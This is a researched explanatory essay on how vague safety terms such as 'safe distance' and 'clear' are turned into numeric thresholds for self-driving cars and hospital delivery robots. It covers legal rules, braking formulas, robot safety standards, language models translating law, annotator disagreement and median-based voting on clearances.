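If the robot injures a patient, a court will consider whether the hospital took enough care, and pointing out that the porters also leave 0.9 metres may be a weak defence. An engineer should therefore check what law and safety standards already require. Lawmakers also use vague words, but judges have had to apply those words to real accidents and have often left a record of how they settled the doubtful cases. Engineers of self-driving cars have done much of the work of turning such records into numbers, especially for the distance between two cars.

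### From "safe distance" to a formula

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic laws, describes a safe distance without giving a figure, as Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. The driver must be able to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop. Germany's road traffic regulation, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), has nearly the same test. The gap must as a rule be large enough for the driver to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly.

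Both texts state a purpose, and an engineer can calculate the distance that achieves it. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* follows another travelling at speed *u*. The leading car brakes, losing *c* metres per second of speed every second. The driver behind takes δ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of *b*.

- During the reaction time, the following car covers *v*δ.
- Braking to a stop takes it *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*b*).
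- By the same reasoning, the leading car covers *u*²/(2*c*) before it stops.

The following car stops in time if the gap makes up the difference:

$$\text{gap} \ge v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2c}$$

If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a reaction time of 1 second, *b* = 6 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 metres.

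German drivers use a simpler rule of thumb, a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour. At 108 kilometres per hour that is 54 metres, close to the result of the formula. This gap grows in proportion to speed, while braking distances grow with the square of speed, so the two methods don't always agree. With these values, the formula gives the larger gap above about 138 kilometres per hour.

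The StVO contains the half-the-speedometer rule only for certain vehicles that may drive on ice or snow without winter tyres. Those vehicles may not exceed 50 kilometres per hour, so the provision never requires a following distance of more than 25 metres. The rule is also used to set penalties. According to Wolff (2022), a private analysis of following distances, a driver gets a fine and a penalty point for keeping less than five tenths of half the speedometer reading, which is 27 metres at 108 kilometres per hour.

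Austria's supreme court (OGH, 1967) instead held that a gap of about the reaction distance is normally enough, unless circumstances require more. With a one-second reaction time, that is 30 metres. The formula gives the same result if both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally well, because the two braking distances cancel out.

A driver who stays 40 metres behind at 108 kilometres per hour would therefore normally satisfy the Austrian court and avoid the German fine, but would fall short of both the rule of thumb and the 48.75 metres. An engineer who copies a number from the law needs to know its purpose. The 27 metres is the distance below which the authorities punish a driver, so it is a poor target for a machine that could easily keep a larger gap.

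Judges also consider how long a driver stays too close to the car ahead. Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a guide from a German legal publisher, says drivers who blame a tailgater for pushing them too close usually fail with this defence. The police video covers at least 300 to 400 metres, which a court in Bamberg considered too far to excuse. At 108 kilometres per hour, driving 300 metres takes ten seconds. So "safe distance" needs a duration as well as a distance, as "stop" did in Tesla's recalls.

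### Where the vagueness goes

The formula has no vague words, but someone has to choose δ, *b* and *c*. BGN, a German accident insurer, calls the StVO's distance rule unspecific. It gives stopping distances from 100 kilometres per hour of 130 metres with normal braking and 80 metres in an emergency. With a one-second reaction, these figures imply braking at about 3.8 and 7.4 metres per second squared. So even for one driver in one car on a dry road, *b* can nearly double if the engineer assumes emergency braking instead of normal braking.

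Researchers have made very different choices. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, gave their self-driving car a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very strong brakes. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, simulated cars that all reacted in one second and braked equally hard. For two cars at 108 kilometres per hour, the formula gives:

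| Assumptions | δ (s) | *b* (m/s²) | *c* (m/s²) | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues | 1 | 8 | 8 | 30 m |
| The example above | 1 | 6 | 8 | 48.75 m |
| Normal braking behind an emergency stop | 1 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 88 m |
| The leading car stops dead | 1 | 6 | No limit | 105 m |

Each of the five gaps is "safe" under its own assumptions, although the largest is more than nine times the smallest. In their earlier work, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff assumed no reaction time at all. With equal speeds and equal brakes, the formula would then give a safe gap of almost zero.

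The engineer can measure the reaction time and *b* for the robot or car itself, though *b* changes with the load and the surface. But the following car cannot determine how hard the car ahead is able to brake, so *c* is partly a judgment about which emergencies are worth preparing for.

The formula also needs a correction when the leading car brakes more gently than the one behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second reacts instantly and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The formula requires a gap of only 6.25 metres, because it compares only where the cars would stop. But if they start 10 metres apart, the faster car hits the other after 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof,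 to find the missing condition, which in this example requires a gap of more than 12.5 metres.

### Four steps from legal text to logic

Maierhofer and colleagues worked out a procedure for German motorway rules in general. Their rule about passing on the right shows how it works:

1. *Extract the rule.* They collect statutes, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Under the StVO, when the left lane is stationary or slow, drivers may pass it on the right at a "slightly higher speed" and with extreme caution.
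2. *Make it concrete in ordinary language.* The car may not drive faster than a vehicle to its left, except in listed situations. One exception covers a vehicle in a queue, slow traffic or congestion, if the car is only slightly faster. Lawyers can check this version without reading any logic.
3. *Define the terms as tests.* "Slightly higher speed" becomes a speed difference above zero and below 5.55 metres per second.
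4. *Write the formula.* They use metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL that builds its formulas from statements that are true or false.

Leaving out two other exceptions, the result is roughly

$$G\,\big((\mathit{left} \wedge \mathit{faster}) \rightarrow (\mathit{slowtraffic} \wedge \mathit{slightly})\big)$$

Here *left* means the other vehicle is to the left, *faster* means the car is overtaking it, *slowtraffic* means the other vehicle is in one of the three kinds of slow traffic, and *slightly* means the speed difference passes the test. "Extreme caution" is left out because nobody defined a test for it.

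The numbers for this and several other terms were:

| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Braking "abruptly" with no vehicle ahead | Losing speed faster than 2 m/s² |
| "Slightly higher speed" | Less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
| Queue of vehicles | At least three vehicles ahead at 60 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Congestion | The same, at 10 km/h or less |
| Impeding the traffic flow | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could drive |
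| Standing still | Speed within 0.01 m/s of zero |

The paper calls these values "user-defined", but some may have a legal origin. Taxi Times, a German trade magazine, gives the same 60 and 20 kilometres per hour for passing on the right and credits them to the StVO. The relevant section of the StVO, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, contains neither number. Maierhofer and colleagues cite a legal commentary alongside this rule, so the figures may come from the commentary or from court decisions it discusses. If so, changing 20 to 25 could conflict with a court decision as well as with the researchers' choice.

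Turning a law into a formula can lose part of its meaning, as the formal definition of abrupt braking shows. The StVO forbids hard braking without a compelling reason, but the formula accounts only for other vehicles. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared to avoid a person on an otherwise empty motorway would break the formal rule, though any court would accept that reason.

Legal research can also reveal distinctions that the text of a law doesn't show. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, a team that included robot-law researchers, studied the rule that an overtaking driver must not "endanger" anyone behind. German courts had decided that the overtaking driver may make a following driver slow down if that driver can do so safely, but must not force others to brake when returning to the right lane. The team's formulas don't capture this distinction because they use the same kind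 of safe-distance test for both situations.

The StVO also requires drivers to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". The team took this to mean the exact moment when the gap becomes large enough. Their simulated car broke this rule because it didn't move back at that moment, but it satisfied a weaker version that only forbade returning too early. A usable rule would need a grace period, which the StVO doesn't specify.

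Lawyers can say whether a court would be likely to accept a number, even when they can't supply it themselves. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe having legal experts check added thresholds to make sure they are legally defensible. They also point out that STL can measure how far a car is from breaking a rule. A car that keeps a distance of 50 metres when the formula requires 48.75 has a margin of 1.25 metres. An engineer can use these margins to see which verdicts would change if a court preferred a slightly different threshold.

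The choice of numbers affects who appears to break the law. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicle recordings, mostly from German motorways, and found that only 63 percent of the vehicles kept the safe distance. They assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is much shorter than most people's. A more realistic one would have increased the required gap and lowered the percentage of vehicles that kept it.

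### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety adds

A car that must keep a minimum gap also needs rules for what to do when someone else makes the gap too small. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) addresses this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is based on the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

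RSS allows for a following car that speeds up before it reacts. If *a* is its greatest acceleration during the reaction time, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\ v\delta + \frac{a\delta^2}{2} + \frac{(v+a\delta)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2c}\right)$$

With *a* = 2 and the other values from the first example, the gap rises from 48.75 to about 60 metres.

The model then defines a "proper response". For the first δ seconds after the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than *a*. After that it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. If two cars collide, the one that failed to respond properly is responsible. A car must also not cut in recklessly, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Because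 "right-of-way is given, not taken", having priority doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone who ignores it.

In RSS, *b* is the braking that the following car must deliver, even if its brakes are capable of more. If *b* is 6, a car has to brake very hard whenever another vehicle cuts in too closely. Lowering *b* to 3 makes the response much gentler, but it increases the required gap at 108 kilometres per hour to 145 metres, and other drivers would constantly move into that gap.

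Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than *c* or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked such a proof by computer and generated code from the verified model so that engineers could test it in simulation. But these proofs depend on assumptions about real brakes and roads. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) note that somebody still has to show that a particular car meets those assumptions in different weather and road conditions.

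They also translated two of the RSS rules into STL and checked recordings of human drivers against them. They found that violations were infrequent when they assumed fast reactions, whereas Maierhofer and colleagues had found that more than a third of drivers kept too little distance. The two studies used different recordings and formulas, so the different results don't show that either is wrong. They are another reason to ask for the parameters before accepting a claim that most drivers are safe.

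Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can supply the parameters, so they want regulators to set the values. If *c* is unlimited, a car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. If *c* is too low, an ordinary emergency stop can cause a crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that the choice is not purely technical, because RSS separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and that line depends on what a particular society accepts.

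### "Keep clear" in robot standards

The formula for robots near people works in much the same way, except that the person may be walking towards the machine. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's content in Part 2, which covers complete robot installations. A hospital's delivery robot falls outside that standard, but its engineer can still use the same reasoning.

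Suppose the robot travels at speed *v*, takes δ seconds to react and brakes at a rate of *b*. It comes to rest after δ + *v*/*b* seconds. If a person walks towards it at speed *w* throughout, the necessary separation is

$$S = w\left(\delta+\frac{v}{b}\right) + v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2b} + C + Z$$

The first term is how far the person walks, and the next two are how far the robot travels. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach towards the robot before the sensor detects it, and *Z* covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second straight towards the robot.

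With invented values of δ = 0.2 seconds, *b* = 1 metre per second squared, *Z* = 10 centimetres and *C* = 0, the separation is:

| Robot's speed | Separation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 2.2 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.9 m |

In the two-metre corridor, a robot and a person at opposite walls are a metre apart. The robot would have to slow to about a quarter of a metre per second to pass anyone without stopping, so the porters' 0.9 metres would be adequate only at that speed. As with cars, much of the result depends on assumptions, such as a person's speed of 1.6 metres per second. A patient on crutches is much slower than that, and a running child is faster.

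This calculation gives the minimum distance needed to prevent injury. It wasn't meant to measure comfort, and the two can conflict. The formula has to allow for someone suddenly walking forward, so it requires much more distance than people left when they stopped Gao and colleagues' robot. But it doesn't account for people's dislike of being overtaken. It also always requires less room for a slower robot, although Neggers and colleagues found that the slowest robot wasn't always the most comfortable.

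The standard's other main approach permits contact between a robot and a person if the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. These limits are based largely on when people begin to feel pain, so a light, padded delivery robot might meet them even if it repeatedly bumped into patients and made them uncomfortable. An engineer should therefore find the safety distance and the comfortable distance separately and use the larger one. If patients are content with 60 centimetres but the robot needs 90 to stop in time, it should keep 90 centimetres away.

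### Language models that read the law

Translating laws by hand takes so long that researchers have begun to use language models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. They asked GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025, to turn each rule into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their best prompt told the model to identify who must do what and describe the traffic scene before writing the code.

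With this prompt, the model got 5 of the 20 rules wrong. Two simpler prompts, each with 19 worked examples, produced 8 and 9 errors. With so few rules, a difference of three or four errors could be due to chance. The mistakes included confusing "and" with "or" and losing the connection between a narrow lane and the ban on overtaking in it.

Even the correct translations may not be usable in a car. One rule lets a driver overtake beside the line while keeping a "sufficient distance" from other road users, and another allows crossing the line only in "exceptional cases". The researchers marked the best prompt's versions of both as correct. They explain that the model often turned such phrases into named conditions, such as `safe_distance`, without a number. This is faithful to the law, but the car can't check the condition. A newer model would probably make fewer logical mistakes, but it can't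 find a number that isn't in the text. If it proposed one, someone would have to justify it.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system built from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. A small language model first matches each provision to the situations it covers, such as a T-junction or a work zone. When a car enters one of these situations, the system finds the provisions that apply and lists what the car must and must not do.

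About 24 percent of the situations that the model assigned to provisions were wrong, and it missed about 5 percent of the right ones. The researchers also scored the wording of the system's final lists against a human-written answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system scored 0.73 for what a car must do and 0.77 for what it must not do, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39.

That is a large improvement, but word overlap is a poor test of thresholds. Suppose the right answer is "keep at least 50 metres behind the vehicle in front" and the system writes 100 instead of 50. Nine of the ten words match, so a word-by-word comparison gives 0.9, although the distance has doubled. An engineer would need a separate count of wrong numbers, which the paper doesn't report.

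Jian and colleagues also installed the system as a monitor in 20 self-driving systems at a national competition in China, and experts confirmed the violations it found. More than half of the driving systems failed to give way properly to pedestrians, emergency vehicles or other traffic with priority, and 85 percent crossed lane markings illegally. The ban on crossing a double solid line is one of the most precise rules in traffic law, so vague wording can't explain all of these failures.

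### Leaving the law vague or fixing a number

Lawyers call a provision with a definite test, such as a speed limit, a *rule*, and one such as "sufficient distance" a *standard*. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in timing, since lawmakers work out the details of a rule before people act, while a court works out the details of a standard afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply because everyone has to predict what a court will decide. A rule is therefore more worthwhile the more often the same situation occurs. If a hospital needs 40 hours to settle on a fixed clearance for a robot, but an hour to judge each complaint that the robot wasn't "clear", the fixed clearance saves time after 40 complaints.

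Standards are easiest to justify when situations vary in ways that lawmakers can't list. The StVO requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, mainly by slowing down and being ready to brake. A single number could hardly suit both a toddler with a ball and a man on crutches. Zin and colleagues note that drafters choose open terms so that courts can adapt them to different circumstances.

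Fixed numbers also tend to need exceptions. The StVO requires a "sufficient" side distance when overtaking, and for motor vehicles passing pedestrians or cyclists it sets this at 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. But cyclists can ride up beside cars waiting at a junction, which would put the drivers in breach as soon as they moved off, so the regulation suspends the number there. China's 50-metre following distance lacks a suitable exception for congestion, where most recorded drivers broke it. Germany's 50-metre rule for heavy lorries and buses on motorways applies only above 50 kilometres per hour.

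Fixed numbers let people know in advance what is required and help courts treat similar cases alike. They also make violations easier to check. Maierhofer and colleagues add that traffic law is vague partly because courts often have to decide with little evidence. A judge who can't establish whether the gap was 40 or 50 metres can't apply a threshold of 48.75 metres. Self-driving cars record distances and speeds continuously, so this reason for vagueness is weaker for them.

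Kaplow's argument about frequency also supports using numbers for machines, since a fleet of robots may pass people thousands of times a day under the same settings. More importantly, a machine needs numbers before any court has decided what a vague word means. If lawmakers leave "safe distance" open, the manufacturer has to choose δ, *b* and *c* before the car leaves the factory, perhaps without telling anyone. The vague law therefore leaves discretion to engineers as well as judges.

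The Austrian court's approach seems the most useful for such machines. The court gave a distance that is normally enough but accepted that some circumstances require more. A regulator could publish values for ordinary conditions and keep a general duty of care for all others. On the ward, the hospital could set a normal clearance for the robot and require more around anyone who is unsteady on their feet, though the engineer would then have to decide how the robot recognises such a person.

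## When the people affected want different thresholds

People on a hospital ward can disagree about a robot's clearance even when it meets every law and safety standard. At 90 centimetres, a porter may complain that the robot keeps backing out of the corridor, while a patient on crutches flinches whenever it passes. The engineer needs to know why they disagree before compromising or siding with one of them, because some disagreements disappear once people have watched the same robot.

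### Four reasons to disagree

Suppose a nurse says that the robot is clear of people at 70 centimetres and a patient says that it isn't. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can be true:

| Reason | On the ward | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| They use the word differently | For the nurse, "clear" starts at 60 cm, and for the patient at 90 | Show both of them the same passes on either side of 70 cm |
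| They picture different situations | She imagines the robot meeting her head-on, and the patient imagines it coming from behind | Show both of them one particular pass and see if they still disagree |
| They bear different costs | A collision would bruise the nurse but could break the patient's hip | Ask whether the pass was clear, then whether they would accept it every day |
| They dispute what the word ought to mean | They agree on all the facts and want the ward to adopt different standards | Ask them to make their case without the word "clear" |

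People easily picture different situations when a questionnaire doesn't describe one. *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that the distance people prefer depends on the robot's size, direction of movement and social role, so a comfortable distance in one study may not be comfortable elsewhere. The person's posture may matter too. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) describes a study in which 30 people tended towards longer distances when lying down than when standing. A patient on a trolley and a nurse standing beside it could therefore ask for different clearances without disagreeing about how the robot should treat either of them.

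People who use a word differently may have different cut-offs, or they may be judging by different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, found a way to separate the two. They asked 250 psychology students which of 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, such as sports and fish. If everybody judges sports by physical effort, strict students may accept only hiking and lenient ones may accept darts as well, but nobody should accept darts and reject hiking. A student who cares more about rules and competition might accept darts and reject hiking. Verheyen and Storms looked for groups of students who ranked the items differently, while allowing for stricter and more lenient students within each group.

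For fruits, vegetables and furniture, a model that treated the students as a single group fit their answers best. For sports, the best model had two groups, with 51 and 49 percent of the students. One group was more likely to accept darts as a sport than hiking, and the other the reverse. A one-group model's predictions for these items fell between the two groups and described neither. Yet the groups' overall rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. People can agree about most cases and still use different criteria, and the difference shows only in doubtful cases.

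On the ward, the engineer could have the robot pass the patient at 60 centimetres from the front and at 90 from behind. If she calls the closer pass clear but not the farther one, she is judging by something besides distance, and she may still object after the engineer has increased *d*.

The opposite pattern appears in *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability. Four people rated how harmful various prompts were. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but one rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4. The raters seem to share a criterion but apply different cut-offs, although four raters are too few to say how common this is.

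### What an average hides

As with the nurses at the two hospitals, pooling everyone's answers into one response curve can make firm disagreement look like hesitation. Suppose half the people on the ward have thresholds near 60 centimetres, the other half have thresholds near 120, and each person is quite sure of their own. About 49 percent then say the robot is clear at 80 centimetres, 50 percent at 90 and 51 percent at 100. The engineer can detect the two clusters from this flat stretch, but only by testing several distances within it.

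Researchers who train AI systems on human judgments have the same problem, because they often reduce several people's answers to one label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 48 of them settled disagreements by simple majority. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied how this affected a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, they disagreed about 950 posts, and for 405 of these (43 percent) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

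The annotators also marked the words that led them to their label. In 58 percent of the pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", the words both people marked made up more than half of all the words either marked, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. These pairs probably read the post the same way but drew the line in different places, though Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are not enough to rule out carelessness. The remaining 57 percent of disputed posts included at least one "normal" label, so most of the disagreement was not only about the line between offence and hatred.

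A model trained on the majority labels correctly labelled 80 percent of the posts that people agreed on and 58 percent of the others. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a 2–1 vote is a less reliable answer to score against. More worryingly, the model's average confidence was 71 percent when it got a post on the hateful–offensive boundary wrong. A version that learned each annotator's labels separately was only 50 percent confident in such cases, though it was also wrong more often. Similarly, if two out of three patients call 70 centimetres clear and the engineer records only "clear", the robot's file omits the disagreement.

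### Arguing about what "clear" should mean

The nurse and the patient might agree about the distance, the situation and the likely consequences, and still argue about whether the robot was clear. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such arguments metalinguistic negotiations. Their paper *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) begins with R. M. Hare's story of a missionary who meets a group of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to very different people. They seem to really disagree, even though on a simple view they mean different things by the word and are talking past each other.

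Sundell and Plunkett explain in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that speakers in such a dispute are negotiating how to use their words, including "how to precisify vague terms", rather than asserting conflicting contents. A patient who says "That's not clear" may be proposing a standard for the ward. This matters in practice because the robot will follow whichever standard wins.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiations of this kind are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The ward example partly supports the first half of the objection, because the nurse and the patient could stop using the word "clear" and still disagree about whether the robot should pass people at 70 centimetres. It is worth asking them to try. If they then have nothing left to argue about, the ward can adopt whichever definition is convenient. If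 they still disagree, the dispute is about late medicines and frightened patients, which a definition can't settle.

### Breaking the answers down by group

Northern Arizona University has had delivery robots on its paths since 2019. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues surveyed 522 people there for *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022). Of these, 61 percent said they were comfortable sharing paths with the robots as pedestrians, and 12 percent said they were not. Participants also watched two videos of a robot coming straight at a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped aside about three seconds before they would have collided in one video, and about one second before in the other.

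When rating the one-second video, people who had ever changed their path because of a robot had about 40 percent lower odds of giving a higher comfort rating, after the researchers accounted for their other answers. People who ordered from the robots at least twice a month had about 38 percent higher odds. Neither difference was detectable in the three-second video, probably because three seconds was enough for most people in both groups. A survey that used only that video would have missed the disagreement. In similar videos from a cyclist's point of view, people who had changed their path were less comfortable at both one and three seconds, perhaps because three seconds already leaves little margin on a bicycle.

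This doesn't show that using the robots makes people comfortable with them, since people who like robots may order more often. The sample was also young, with 96 percent aged 18 to 24. Breakdowns by group can also contain simple errors. The text says that 76 percent of women and 61 percent of men were comfortable sharing paths as pedestrians, but the counts printed beside those figures work out to 61 and 62 percent.

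Age and gender may be the wrong groups to compare. Neither had an effect in the study of people lying down and standing, and research on annotators is mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared several sets of ratings. In one about safety, 123 people rated each item and agreement was only 0.24 (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), but demographics explained little of the disagreement. In ratings of doctor-patient conversations, age was a strong predictor. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people's individual rating habits or moral values predicted their safety labels better than demographics did, although this information is expensive to collect.

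Groups can also give different reasons for the same verdict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different demographic groups seemed to follow when judging AI answers. Some rules that appeared in only one group predicted different verdicts, but others led to verdicts that both groups shared. An engineer who hears porters talk about "room to steer" and patients talk about "not being startled" should check whether the two groups reject different passes.

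For the hospital robot, the most useful groups are probably those with different things at stake: people on crutches, people lying on trolleys, people the robot has already bumped, and staff waiting for deliveries.

### Who has to be asked

The ward manager gave the instruction, and the nurses who order medicines use the robot. Patients receive the medicines but must share the corridor with the robot, as must visitors, who don't benefit from it. If the engineer asks only the manager and the nurses, the answers will come from people who benefit from quick deliveries. The dressing robot's requirements had a similar gap because an expert provided the numbers.

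Han, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* that most people who meet a robot on a pavement are bystanders, not users. They interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of whom used wheelchairs. Ten worried about having too little space to get around a robot, and 14 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement. Yet 12 of the 15 were interested in using delivery robots themselves, so the interests of users and bystanders are not always opposed.

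Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops to let someone pass may stop exactly where a wheelchair needs to go. Steering around it takes effort and precision, especially in a manual wheelchair. When the instruction is to "wait a couple of seconds", the manager may think a longer wait is more considerate, but for these people it could mean a longer obstruction. They would be asking for a different place to stop more than for a different τ.

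People with similar disabilities didn't all want the same thing. Some found a large robot frightening, but one wheelchair user warned that people in wheelchairs might not notice a small one. Han and colleagues found no design feature that all the participants agreed on. The participants were responding to pictures and videos over a video call. Also, 15 interviews can show which problems exist but not how common they are.

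The roboticists whom Han and colleagues interviewed said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong. In Britain, bystanders are now making this complaint in public. *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), by the pedestrian charity Living Streets, says that Starship Technologies set up a robot base at a scout hut in Sheffield without telling residents or council planners. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) says that contacting disability organisations is one of the first things the company does in a new place. Both could be true, since Starship could talk to a charity for blind people without telling nearby residents.

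By October 2026, Living Streets wanted a complete ban on delivery robots. According to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), the charity cited a YouGov poll in which 60 percent of people said the robots should not be on pavements, but gave no sample size. The charity's own campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, gives the figure as "half". The government plans trials and has promised detailed public consultation before any permanent rules.

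Polls like this measure how many people object, but not what threshold they want. A person who opposes the robots may want them to stay two metres away, move more slowly, or be removed altogether. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a survey of 1,053 Londoners for the city's government, found that 42 percent opposed driverless taxis and 29 percent supported them. Disabled Londoners were more likely to worry about how the cars would respond to unexpected situations. An engineer could use that finding to decide whom to interview next, but would still not know how much room the cars should leave.

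A sample can include disabled people but leave out those whose disabilities are relevant. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) surveyed 212 people about crossing the road in front of automated vehicles, and 27 of them (12.7 percent) reported a disability or chronic condition. The common ones were general health conditions, attention deficits and mental health conditions. The percentage alone doesn't show whether any respondent was blind or used a wheelchair. A sample can also leave out a whole group. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of who finds AI-generated images harmful, had no children among its raters and couldn't compare age groups. On the ward, a child or a patient with dementia may be unable to answer questions about clearance, so the engineer has to watch how they react or ask someone who knows them.

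### The median

Even the right people may give the engineer different answers. Suppose the engineer asks five people how much room the robot should leave in the hospital's entrance hall, and they answer 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The hall has space for any of these. The mean is 1.4 metres and the median, the middle answer, is 1.2 metres.

With the mean, people can gain by exaggerating. If the last person says 5.0 instead of 2.5, the mean rises to 1.9, closer to what he wants. By claiming 8.0, he could get exactly 2.5. The median stays at 1.2 for any answer he gives above 1.2. A smaller answer could only lower it, moving it further from what he wants. The same is true in reverse for the person who wants 0.8.

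This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite distance and likes other distances less the farther they are from it on either side. Voting theorists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preference. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified the strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, which, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, are the generalised medians. To use one, the organiser adds some fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and takes the median of them all. With *n* voters and *n* − 1 phantoms, this method covers every strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike and never picks a distance when everybody would prefer another. Groups can't gain by coordinating false answers either.

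With five people there are four phantoms. If distances can run from 0 to 5 metres, the organiser can place them in many ways:

| Phantom votes | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0 and two at 5 m | 1.2 m | Gives the ordinary median |
| One at 0 and three at 5 m | 1.5 m | Gives four of the five people at least as much room as they asked for |
| Four at 5 m | 2.5 m | Gives everyone at least as much room as they asked for |
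| Four at 1.5 m | 1.5 m | Keeps a default of 1.5 m unless all five want more or all five want less |

A hospital can therefore favour cautious people without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. But someone has to place the phantoms, and they should do it before the votes come in, because anyone who has already seen the five wishes can produce almost any result by choosing the rule.

Phantoms spread evenly over the range give minorities some influence. Suppose the allowed range is 0.5 to 1.5 metres, three porters want 0.5, and two patients want 1.5. The ordinary median is 0.5, so the patients' votes have no effect. With phantoms at 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the median of all nine numbers is 0.9, which is also the mean of the five real votes. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports a proof that, for dividing a budget between two uses, this is the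 only continuous strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and gives each side influence in proportion to its numbers. Proportional influence doesn't guarantee a good compromise, because if the patients still flinch at 0.9 metres, the robot has lost time without helping them.

### Where the median fails

The median doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. If everyone minds each centimetre equally, it gives the smallest total discomfort. In the entrance hall, the five people's distances from the median of 1.2 metres add up to 2.2 metres, compared with 2.4 for the mean of 1.4. But suppose the person who wants 2.5 metres has brittle bones and minds each missing metre ten times as much as the others mind an extra one. The total discomfort is then 13.9 units at 1.2 metres, nearly all of it his, and 5.5 units at 2.5 metres.

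Differences this large are plausible. RNIB, a British charity for blind people, reports in its campaign against pavement parking that 92 percent of blind and partially sighted people have had to move into the road. Stepping off the kerb may delay someone who can see the traffic by a second or two, but it is dangerous for someone who can't.

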